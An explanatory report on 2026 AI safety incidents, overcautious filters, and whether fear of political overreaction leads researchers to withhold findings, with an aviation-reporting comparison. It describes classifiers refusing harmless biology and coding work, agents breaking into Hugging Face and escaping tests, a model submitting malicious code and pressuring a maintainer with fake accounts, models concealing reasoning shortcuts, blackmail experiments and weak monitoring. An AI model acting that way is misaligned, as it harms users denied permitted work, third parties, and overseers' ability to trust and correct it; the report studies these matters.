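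Anthropic said at launch that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. If the figure was 5% and one session in 10,000 was dangerous, at least 499 of every 500 sessions that triggered a filter were harmless. Outside testers found much higher rates in some subjects. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, from the AI newsletter The Batch, reports most of their results. The last row comes from an unsigned test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*.

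| What testers gave Fable 5 | Share refused or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis' mixture of ten tests | About 8% of tasks |
| Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks | About 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |
| 120 multiple-choice exam questions | 36% |

The tester deliberately chose many sensitive subjects and asked only 15 questions in each, so the 36% isn't an estimate for ordinary users. The differences between subjects are more informative. The filter blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but only 11 of 15 in virology, where the danger presumably lies. It blocked none of the 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, and Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions in the test.

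Anthropic had deliberately set the filters to block a "safety margin" of requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who found a small gap would reach only harmless material. This made the model harder to misuse. When an automated attacker tried to get models to carry out simple hacking tasks, it succeeded in 57% of them with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argues that the alternative in biology was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while researchers built a more precise filter. That is a fair defense of a temporary measure, because programmers and lawyers got the model sooner and biology students could still use Opus 4.8. But Anthropic took this precaution before any public failure, so it can't show how companies react to one.

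Anthropic added a filter to Fable 5 before the model returned in July. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the model's results before and after. On office-type professional tasks, its success rate hardly changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%. On software engineering, it fell by about 10 points to 54.8%, which cut its lead over Opus 4.8 roughly in half. Almost all of that drop came from diagnosing faults in running software, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. Mercor didn't count how many requests the filter had blocked, but the drop came in the kind of work where Anthropic had expected more false alarms.

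The filter stopped a technique that apparently gave attackers nothing new, so it was an overcorrection as a way of reducing risk. It may still have been well worth its drawbacks because it helped get the product back on sale. A company facing an angry regulator needs permission to sell as well as a safer product, so the filter's drawbacks are partly a result of the government's decision.

The restrictions then loosened fairly quickly. In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology filter's rules with advice from experts and retrained it, which cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. In September it released Fable 5.1, and some users could expect about 60% fewer interruptions over cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Customers had made the loss of usefulness visible by threatening to leave. Joseph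 Perla, whose company directs requests to different AI models, told Axios that his customers had wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interruptions.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the new model lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code and, in some cases, may write an input that demonstrates one. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do something close to this in June, and the government treated it as an emergency. Less than three months later it was an ordinary feature, though Anthropic still blocks working exploits and the search for flaws in compiled programs, which it considers more useful to attackers. The reversal supports the view that June's reaction was excessive, but it isn't conclusive, because Anthropic had also used the time to work out which tasks favor defenders.

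### ChatGPT and mental health

OpenAI tightened ChatGPT's safeguards in late summer 2025, as it faced the Raine family's lawsuit and growing concern about teenagers. In August it added reminders to take a break and said that ChatGPT should help people think through decisions such as whether to leave a partner, rather than tell them what to do. In September it began sending conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower model that reasons before it answers, even if the user had chosen a different one.

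Many adults objected, including some who used ChatGPT for fiction or company and complained that an ordinary emotional remark could switch them to a colder model without their consent. On October 14, Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to be careful about mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no mental health problems. He said the company had mitigated the serious problems and had better tools, so it could relax the restrictions in most cases. He also said ChatGPT would be able to act more like a friend for users who wanted that, and that verified adults would get erotica in December, though OpenAI later postponed the erotica.

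Adler criticized the announcement from the other direction, arguing in the *New York Times* that people deserved more than the company's word that it had fixed the problem, and asking it to publish evidence. About two weeks after Altman's post, OpenAI released self-harm test results in which 9% of the updated model's answers in difficult conversations were still unacceptable. The figures didn't include how often the September system had switched people who were in no distress, so they couldn't settle the adults' complaint either.

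A filter for suicidal intent would raise far fewer false alarms per correct detection than an equally accurate filter for hacking or weapons, because signs of suicidal intent are more common. If it caught 95% of the 0.15% of weekly users who show these signs and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would flag about seven people who didn't need help for each one who did, compared with 105 for hacking or weapons. The burden on those seven would also be light if the only consequence was that a more careful model answered them. Switching models therefore looks proportionate, provided that OpenAI tells users about it. Making ChatGPT more guarded with everyone is harder to defend, because it burdens hundreds of people for each person at risk.

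Loosening the restrictions wasn't necessarily reckless, since a company that never relaxes an emergency measure will be stuck with its drawbacks after the emergency ends. But OpenAI announced the change before it published the evidence, and a warmer, more humanlike chatbot could bring back the emotional dependence that had worried people. Paying users had strongly favored that style. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many of them protested that the company brought the old model back within days.

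### Do the fixes last?

Some fixes stay in place for years. In 2015, Google Photos labeled a picture of two Black people "gorillas". Google apologized and stopped the software from using the label. *Wired* found in 2018 that searches for gorillas, chimpanzees and monkeys still returned nothing, and the *New York Times* found in 2023 that the app still couldn't find a gorilla. The block prevented a repeat of an insulting error and barely inconvenienced users, so it is hard to call it disproportionate. But it only removed the label that had made headlines, and didn't show whether the software had become any better at recognizing Black people.

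The GPT-4o rollback had a similar limitation. It removed the flattery users were mocking online and restored an earlier version OpenAI described as more balanced. Adam Raine had died two weeks before the update, so the conversations in his parents' complaint were with earlier versions. If their allegations are right, the version OpenAI restored may have had a much more serious fault than flattery, which few people outside the company knew about in April. OpenAI wrote in August that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependence.

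Anthropic's second biology filter comes closer to fixing a cause. The first couldn't distinguish school lessons from weapons research, so Anthropic retrained it to do so instead of adding individual topics to a list of exceptions. The new filter still sends virology, toxicology and molecular design requests to a weaker model, so professional biologists lose the most. Their requests resemble dangerous ones, so Anthropic has a program that gives verified life scientists looser safeguards.

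## Does fear of overreaction change what safety researchers publish?

AI companies do hold back research, but there is very little evidence that they do so because they fear overreaction, such as a shutdown or a bad law. People who withhold a finding rarely explain why, and they usually have other reasons as well. Keeping quiet out of fear of overreaction would be a chilling effect, in which people refrain from lawful and useful conduct because they fear the consequences. This would matter because a fault has to be found before a company can repair it and revealed before officials can respond to it.

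### When is it worth publishing?

A researcher who takes the political reaction into account should publish when:

**expected benefit > chance of a harmful reaction × cost of that reaction**

The benefits of publishing a fault in an AI system include warning users, helping other developers fix the same fault, and keeping the government from doing too little. Researchers weighing these against the risk of overreaction should count only the risk that publication adds, because silence would not prevent an overreaction if officials will learn of the danger anyway.

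Suppose 100 research teams each test a different AI model to see how often it sabotages its user's work, and a harmful reaction to any one result would cost $50 million.

| Result | Teams | Sabotage rate | Benefit of publishing | Chance of a harmful reaction | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 60 | 1% | $2 million | 1% | $0.5 million | Publish |
| Worrying | 30 | 5% | $5 million | 5% | $2.5 million | Publish |
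| Alarming | 10 | 30% | $20 million | 50% | $25 million | Withhold |

Each team made a sensible decision by its own estimates, but the 90 published results have an average sabotage rate of 2.3%, and none is above 5%. The true average is 5.1%. Officials who read every published paper would think sabotage is less than half as common as it is, and they would not know that the worst models exist.

This happens only if the chance of a harmful reaction rises faster than the benefit of publishing. In the example, an alarming result is four times as valuable as a worrying one but ten times as likely to provoke a harmful reaction. If the alarming result were worth $30 million, the teams would publish it. A company may also count its own lost sales in full and ignore most of the public's benefit, which would make it quicker to withhold results than an academic.

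Nobody can precisely estimate the chance of a harmful reaction, and the White House has made it harder by keeping its framework for reviewing new models secret. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called that decision "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’*). Researchers can't predict which finding will get a model restricted if they don't know what officials are looking for.

Outsiders might hope to infer bad results from a team's silence. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers why this can work. If buyers know that a seller has information about a product's quality, they will assume the worst when the seller hides it, so every seller except the worst has a reason to disclose. In the example, anyone who knew that all 100 teams had run the test could work out that the ten silent ones had alarming results.

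Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, showed in 1985 that this reasoning fails when outsiders don't know whether the seller has any information. If another 100 teams never ran the sabotage test, there are 110 silent teams, and only ten of them, or 9%, are hiding a result. Outsiders can infer very little from silence, so a team can safely withhold a result. Medicine reduces this problem by having researchers register clinical trials before starting them. AI developers mostly don't announce the tests they run on unreleased models.

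### Other reasons to stay silent

At least four other motives can produce the same silence, and each calls for a different remedy.

| What people fear | What they tend to hold back | What might persuade them to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Overreaction | Alarming results with no ready fix | Confidence that officials will respond narrowly |
| Misuse of the finding | Methods, such as a working jailbreak | Leaving out the method but reporting the result |
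| Helping competitors | Training techniques and unflattering comparisons | Confidential review by an auditor |
| Lawsuits or loss of access | Tests that a developer's terms forbid, and evidence a plaintiff could use | Legal protection for testers |
| Ridicule as an alarmist | Catastrophic interpretations of a result | Confirmation by other researchers |

Fear of misuse is often a good reason to withhold safety research. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a blog post based partly on conversations with current and former employees, accepts that researchers shouldn't publish details of successful attacks on capable models that are already public. It also lists possible commercial motives for secrecy. A company may want customers to see it as the only safe one, or save a safety technique until new rules make it valuable. It may also hide a technique it considers too expensive to use, so that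 nobody can criticize it for not using it. But the post says that harmless explanations, such as a lack of time to write papers, probably account for most unpublished safety work.

Self-driving car companies behave similarly. The same post describes a 2025 study in which Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in the industry and found that companies kept crash data to themselves partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

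Legal risk mostly affects outside researchers. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) points out that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find their flaws, and that developers have told some researchers to redact their findings.

Ridicule is harder to measure, but people who warn of catastrophe do attract labels like "doomer". Their concern is not unusual among experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

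### What do researchers say?

Few sources separate fear of overreaction from these other motives. The most direct claim comes from a consultancy that the US State Department hired to study AI risk. It relayed a suggestion that one AI company and others like it shaped their published safety research around how the public and governments might react. It also passed on concerns that company lawyers were stopping researchers from mentioning catastrophic risks in their papers. The consultancy doesn't identify in that passage who held these concerns, so outsiders can't check them.

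Published surveys don't settle the question because none seems to cover whether AI safety researchers have withheld a result because they feared the government's response. In one survey, a majority of machine-learning researchers wanted institutions to review papers for potential harm before publication, but that finding is mainly about misuse.

Safety researchers could be asked whether it does. Times Higher Education's *Psychologists self-censoring ‘taboo’ beliefs, survey finds* (2024) describes a study of nearly 500 psychology academics at leading US universities, most of whom admitted to censoring themselves on taboo subjects. They feared for their own jobs and reputations, though, so their answers are weak evidence about whether people censor themselves for fear of a bad law.

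The remaining evidence is a handful of personal accounts collected in the blog post, and they conflict. Leo Gao of OpenAI said the company published most of its research relevant to existential risk, but that other employees might feel more pressure. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said he had met resistance on several projects that drew attention to such risks. A former OpenAI policy researcher said it had become much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Two Anthropic researchers described few constraints beyond the effort of writing a paper and occasional concerns about misuse or commercial harm.

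The remark about solutions fits the decision model best, because dangers with no known fix are the most likely to provoke a blunt response. But a company might also reject such a paper because it makes the product look bad.

### Reported suppression at Google, OpenAI and Meta

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one researcher said, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT.

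Researchers said DeepMind held back work that made Google's models look weak and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, Sherwood News reported in *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A person close to DeepMind told the *Financial Times* that the lab didn't block papers on security flaws and routinely published them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws.

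Most of this looks like commercial secrecy. But a review process designed to protect trade secrets can also stop an alarming paper, and outsiders would never learn why it was stopped. Secrecy may also drive researchers away. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepMind began losing more researchers to competitors around the time it tightened its publication rules, and that 25% of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic. Pay and many other things also affect such moves.

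Outsiders can more easily detect a delay when a company has promised to publish something. In August 2025, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over a late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, as Nolan (2025) reported. They could complain because Google had publicly committed to such reports, whereas outsiders can't object to the delay of a paper they don't know exists.

*Wired* reported in December 2025, citing four people, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left the company that September, wrote in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that because the company was the one putting AI into the world, it should work on solutions as well as publish research on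 difficult subjects. OpenAI also said it had expanded its economic research.

Fear of a public reaction is a plausible motive here, since a forecast of large job losses could encourage new taxes or regulation. Such a forecast could also worry customers and investors, and the published accounts don't show which concern mattered more.

Meta's case involves virtual reality rather than AI, but it has the clearest link between bad publicity and later restrictions on research. In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. Weeks later, according to whistleblowers whose documents reached Congress in 2025, the company changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects, including children. It suggested that researchers involve lawyers, which could keep their messages out of court, or describe their findings more vaguely. One researcher,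 Jason Sattizahn, said his boss had ordered the deletion of a recording of a teenager saying that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in Meta's virtual world.

Meta replied that the whistleblowers had stitched a few examples into a false narrative, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in virtual reality since the start of 2022. It added that privacy law requires companies to delete information collected without a parent's consent from children under 13.

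A company can approve many studies and still soften the worst findings, so the number of approved studies doesn't refute the complaint. But even if the whistleblowers are right, Meta may have feared a proportionate response rather than an overreaction. If adults were propositioning children in its product, strict new rules might have been justified.

### Attacks on outside experts

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris of Luta Security to review Amazon's report on Fable 5 before the government imposed its export controls. Kahn (2026) recounts in *‘Fix this code’* that an unnamed source told Axios this choice may have worsened tensions with the White House and helped bring on the controls, because the administration considered her a "radical Democrat". The source added that Chris Krebs vouching for her analysis hadn't helped. President Trump had fired Krebs as cybersecurity chief after he contradicted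 Trump's claims of widespread fraud in the 2020 election.

This is one anonymous person's account, and officials had other grievances against Anthropic. If it is true, the officials' anger would discourage experts from saying that a danger is small, because Moussouris thought the finding was harmless. That would make the public record too alarming, which is the opposite of what fear of overreaction would do. There is little sign that experts were discouraged. About 100 security professionals had signed the open letter against the controls by June 15, up from just over 40 the evening before, although many may have signed without knowing about the remark.

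Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) attacks METR and similar groups as partisans posing as neutral experts, and cites the support of METR's chief executive for open borders. In the following seven weeks, METR published two of its more critical reviews of Anthropic.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR has read private versions of Anthropic's safety reports, so it knows more than most outsiders about what the company withholds. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment, or pursuit of goals nobody intended, was unlikely as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. But examples Anthropic had left out of the public version made them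 think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

That fits the decision model, since the missing material was more worrying than what remained. But Anthropic may have had a security reason, because an example of failed monitoring could show someone how to evade monitoring. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, even though Jurkovic and colleagues called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

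Anthropic was less open about how much AI speeds up its own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The redactions protect Anthropic's business, but a company worried about a reckless race could also defend them on safety grounds.

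The public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report also gave different impressions. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording hid how close to two the estimate was and how uncertain it was, though it wasn't false. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

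METR's agreement with Anthropic lets it disclose whether the company redacted anything and whether the redactions affected METR's conclusions. This partly solves the problem Dye identified, because readers know when something is missing, even if they don't know what. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a METR pilot in early 2026, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, except where noted, none of them redacted information important to its conclusions. That is fairly good evidence against widespread suppression at these companies, though METR could only judge the material they gave it.

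### Candid disclosures and what prompted them

Several organizations published embarrassing accounts of their own failures in the second half of 2026, soon after Washington showed how harshly it could react.

| Disclosure in 2026 | What prompted it | Could it have stayed hidden? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 21: its agents had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face had announced the attack five days earlier | The attack no, OpenAI's role perhaps |
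| Anthropic, July 30: three intrusions during tests | OpenAI's disclosure, probably | Possibly |
| UK AI Security Institute, August 4: a model had targeted a real developer during its test | The institute's own findings | Only in part, because the developer had seen the activity |
| Anthropic, September 9: a fourth intrusion | Preparing records for METR | Possibly, but METR might have found it |
| Google, October 13: a training error | No known outside pressure | Probably |

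OpenAI couldn't hide the attack because its victim had already announced it. But as Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out, nobody required OpenAI to publish so much detail or to let outsiders investigate. One of those investigators, Ajeya Cotra, concluded that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", which a company afraid of overreaction would be unlikely to want published. However, OpenAI said little about how its agents gained administrator access to a research cluster, and Forlini notes that it didn't publish the exact instructions it had given them.

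In late September, OpenAI disclosed another escape from a test environment and paused training again, Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'*. The first disclosure had already led to several bills, a subpoena and a Senate inquiry, so the second suggests that those responses had not frightened the company into silence. But OpenAI was also under close scrutiny, and it may have disclosed the second escape because hiding it had become riskier.

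*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic found its first three intrusions by searching about 141,000 test records. The search missed a set of records, and staff discovered a fourth intrusion in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, more than 3,000 times as many, and found nothing else as serious. The wider search suggests that the company was not trying to limit what it learned.

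Anthropic was less candid with Congress. In a letter it later walked back, it attributed the intrusions to the misconfigured tests rather than to "misaligned goals". Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better. The letter didn't hide the events from lawmakers, but its explanation made new rules on how models behave seem less necessary.

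The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, exposed a failure in its own testing. It had deliberately left internet access on while Claude Mythos 5 tried to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people or organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted and has stopped leaving internet access on by default.

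In October, the institute published a follow-up investigation that replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't reduce the rate of attacks. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often, but that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models more often recognized that they were in a test. The institute published its own mistake and then questioned a reassuring explanation, but it has no product to protect, so its candor shows little about how companies behave.

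Google's disclosure in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* seems the most voluntary. Google had accidentally penalized a model during training for writing about shortcuts in its reasoning. The shortcuts it discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. No outsider had suffered harm or was likely to discover the error. But Google risked little by admitting it, because the result supported its existing policy of not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning, and no official was likely to pull Gemini off the market over it.

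The more alarming the disclosures in the table were, the less voluntary they were. Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiment is a better example of a company volunteering something alarming. A reader of the closed-door research post complained that news outlets had vilified Claude and so punished Anthropic for its openness. Anthropic had described the first blackmail results when it released Claude Opus 4 that May, and the bad publicity didn't stop it from publishing a larger study of 16 models a month later, though including competitors' models also spread the blame.

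Anthropic also listed several of its own errors in its August risk report. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions accidental training on misaligned behavior and a case where unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. These examples show that companies don't hide everything alarming, but they can't show how much companies do hide, because outsiders can't count unpublished findings.

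### Should researchers consider the political reaction at all?

In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), Painter, of METR, said that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed". A researcher who withholds a result to prevent a bad law makes a policy decision on the public's behalf without telling anyone. That decision may also be a poor one, because political reactions are hard to predict. Moussouris spent years helping to renegotiate export controls, yet Luta Security wrote that nobody had expected them to be applied to Fable 5.

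Concealment can also damage trust more than the original finding would have. Cruise lost its permits partly because California officials thought it had hidden the worst part of a crash. In an older case from the closed-door research post, General Motors recalled cars with a faulty ignition switch about ten years after learning of the fault. It paid compensation for 124 deaths and forfeited $900 million to the US government.

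Alarming opinions often get out even when researchers don't publish them, but in a less useful form. In November 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic employees feared unreleased models were becoming too powerful to use safely, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026). Officials who hear such fears without test results have little basis for deciding how strongly to respond.

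But a careless rule can damage safety research itself. In 2013, governments in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement, added "intrusion software" to their control list. Moussouris writes that the wording was so broad that it also covered reporting software flaws and responding to cyberattacks. Negotiators needed years to win exemptions for defensive work. A researcher who had foreseen this would have had good reason to be careful about how they described the danger.

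False alarms also give officials reason to take a group's later warnings less seriously. Suppose a group has issued ten warnings, of which three proved justified. If it then publishes ten preliminary results and only one holds up, its record falls from 30% to 20%. But withholding all ten would have hidden a real danger. It makes more sense to publish such results with a plain statement of how uncertain they are, or to wait a few weeks to repeat the test if nobody is at immediate risk.

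Fear of political overreaction is a better reason to change how researchers report a result than to withhold it. A report on a dangerous ability would give officials less reason to overreact if it compared the model with others already on sale, estimated how often the behavior occurs, explained how artificial the test was, and suggested the narrowest remedy that would work.

Fear of overreaction can be a reason to publish more, because telling only the developer or the government isn't necessarily safer. Amazon reported its Fable 5 finding privately, so hardly anyone could dispute it, and it led to the harshest response of the year. If Anthropic's comparison with other models had been public the day before the order, officials would have had to answer it.

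### Do companies exaggerate danger to win favorable rules?

Some critics believe AI companies publicize danger because alarm helps them. In October 2025, Trump adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. A month later, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told an alarmed senator that the people behind such reports wanted to regulate open models out of existence. Investors made a similar charge against the proposed slowdown in 2026, according to Platformer.

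The theory is reasonable because the same rule can burden a small company far more than a large one. A $5 million annual audit would take 1% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million, but 0.01% at one that earns $50 billion. Many current proposals exempt smaller developers for this reason, which weakens the theory. A ban on publishing model weights would help companies like Anthropic and OpenAI more, because it would remove competition from free models.

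A draft federal bill from Anthropic that leaked in 2026 gives critics some support. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate whose criticisms Mowshowitz lists, said that the bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and seemed to make it very hard for the executive branch to block an AI company's models. If Calvin read the draft correctly, Anthropic warned of extreme danger and then proposed a law that would have made it very hard for officials to block its own models. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft better, but listed safety measures that he said were commercially costly, including support for California's SB 53 and strict biology filters. Mowshowitz agrees that these measures were costly, but thinks Anthropic had to take several of them for other reasons.

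Anthropic's warnings about Mythos helped persuade the government to take two of the company's models off the market. If the warnings were meant to win favorable treatment, they failed badly, but that doesn't prove Anthropic was sincere. Its motive matters less when outsiders can check the claim. Kahn notes that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks that the UK AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability, so the capability was real.

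A subtler objection is that fear itself becomes an excuse for secrecy. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence leads to decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands. Anthropic's redactions show how this could happen, because a company would remove the same pages whether it was trying to slow a dangerous race or protect its lead. An outside evaluator can confirm that the pages contain sensitive information, but can't easily tell why the company removed them.

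Self-interested alarm would also distort the published record differently from fear of overreaction. A company that wants attention has a reason to publicize dangers that make its product look powerful, such as hacking skill, and to stay quiet about those that make its staff look careless, such as an ignored alert. Gioino reports that Alan Chan of GovAI, a policy research group, said of AI companies in September that "we can't trust them completely" about safety, and that the tests they publish may not represent how they use their models internally. Anthropic and OpenAI did disclose careless mistakes in 2026, but they disclosed the intrusions only after Hugging Face had made the subject hard to ignore.

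## Do protections for people who report failures produce more reports?

If people don't report failures because they fear the consequences, protecting them should produce more reports. Nobody has tried this with AI companies, but aviation regulators have changed the protections for pilots and air traffic controllers several times, and the number of reports usually changed too. The results suggest that fear of punishment does stop people from reporting. We can learn much less from them about researchers who expect a finding to lead to a bad law, because a promise not to punish them doesn't address that worry.

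### How the aviation system works

On December 1, 1974, the crew of a TWA jet misread an ambiguous procedure and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain six weeks earlier. Finlayson and Ims (1983), in *Nuclear-Power-Safety Reporting System*, recount that United had told its pilots and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), about the near miss, but there was no accepted way to warn other airlines.

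The FAA opened a reporting program in May 1975, but pilots mistrusted it because the FAA also punishes them. In April 1976 it handed the work to NASA, which has no power over pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) still works much as it did then:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else in aviation sends NASA a description of something unsafe.
2. NASA checks for crimes and accidents. It forwards those reports, with the name attached, to the Justice Department or to accident investigators, and the sender gets no protection.
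3. Two analysts read each report within five working days. They can phone the sender for details, and they alert the airport or agency responsible if they see a hazard.
4. NASA removes everything that identifies the sender, returns the part of the form with the name on it as proof of filing, and destroys the original. Some of the anonymous reports go into a public database.

The FAA may not use the report as evidence against its sender. If it learns of the mistake another way, it can record a violation but won't fine the sender or suspend their license, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. To qualify, the sender must have filed within 10 days, broken the rule by accident, shown no lack of competence and had no recorded violation in the previous five years.

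### What happened when the protections changed

*The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) covers the history of the American system up to 1979. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007) describes the Danish system from inside the country's aviation regulator. The Dutch case comes from a FlightGlobal report by Moxon.

| Change in protection | Change in reports | What else could explain it |
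|---|---|---|
| US, around 1969: the FAA stopped granting immunity for reports of near collisions | Fell so far that the FAA gave up the program | Pilots may never have trusted the program |
| US, 1976: NASA took over from the FAA | Rose about tenfold | Pilots' and controllers' groups also began recommending it |
| US, 1979: the FAA narrowed its waiver of penalties | Fell by roughly 5% to 24% | A controllers' strike in 1981 |
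| Denmark, 1997: the regulator had to release reports under a freedom-of-information law | Halved between 1996 and 1998 | Accident investigators also stopped sharing some information |
| Netherlands, after a 1998 near miss: prosecutors took three controllers to court | Halved | Unclear, and the figure comes from an agency that opposed such prosecutions |
| Denmark, 2001: a new law made reports confidential and barred punishment | Flight reports rose by more than 75% | The law also made reporting compulsory |

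The last figure comes from Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). Each comparison has a weakness, but the weaknesses differ, so they are unlikely to all bias the results in the same direction. More generally, Dekker and Laursen write that reports increase when a system becomes confidential and can stop when a court threatens to reveal who wrote them.

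The American change of 1976 is the most informative. The FAA's own program had already waived penalties, so the waiver can't explain the tenfold increase in reports. The main difference was who received them. William Reynard, who directed ASRS for NASA, similarly writes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that such a system could conceivably start without a waiver of penalties, but that a ban on using the reports as evidence is essential.

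The events of 1979 support him. Until then, one report protected everyone involved in an incident. Afterwards, it protected only the person who sent it, and only if they had no earlier violation. ASRS received about 16,000 reports in its first 35 months, or 457 a month. Finlayson and Ims put the total at over 32,000 by some point between April 1982 and January 1983, so the next 16,000 took 37 to 46 months, or about 350 to 430 a month. That modest fall may have had another cause. In August 1981, President Reagan fired more than 11,000 striking controllers, and controllers had written almost half of the early reports.

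ASRS now receives more than 10,000 reports in a typical month, according to NASA. The protections can't explain much of the growth, because they have barely changed since 1979. The number of reports also depends on how much people fly. It fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic reduced air travel.

More reports don't automatically make flying safer, and immunity prevents some enforcement. Langhorne Bond, who ran the FAA in 1979, complained that the waiver had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in two years, while the agency completed 324. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have broken a rule. A congressman replied that in 28% of the blocked cases the FAA had failed to check with NASA in time. People also file for reasons other than self-protection. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, says about 42% of reports have nothing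 to do with broken rules.

Denmark offers some evidence of a benefit. Its aviation regulator used the protected reports to trace cases of aircraft straying onto runways mainly to leisure flights at one airport with a complicated layout. Cases involving private aircraft rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 by 2006.

These pilots and controllers feared for their licenses, which is somewhat different from the fear of overreaction at issue in AI. Eisenbraun suspected that some people avoided ASRS because they thought pointing out problems would only lead to more regulation, a concern that an immunity clause would not remove. But Eisenbraun offers no survey or count to support the suspicion, so even in aviation the evidence for a fear of overreaction is a guess.

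### Software flaws and the Wassenaar controls

Software security makes reporting flaws safer through a practice called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, waits while the maker repairs it, and then publishes. Many researchers set a limit of 90 days. The wait protects users from attackers, and the deadline stops the maker from suppressing the report.

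Reporting works only if the researcher doesn't expect to be sued or prosecuted. Before 2016, an outsider who found a security flaw in a Pentagon website had no clearly legal way to report it. That November, the Defense Department published a policy promising not to take legal action against people who followed its rules, and by March 2024 it had processed 50,000 reports. Nobody knows how many flaws people had previously found and kept to themselves, so there is no proper baseline, but probably few of those reports would have arrived without the policy.

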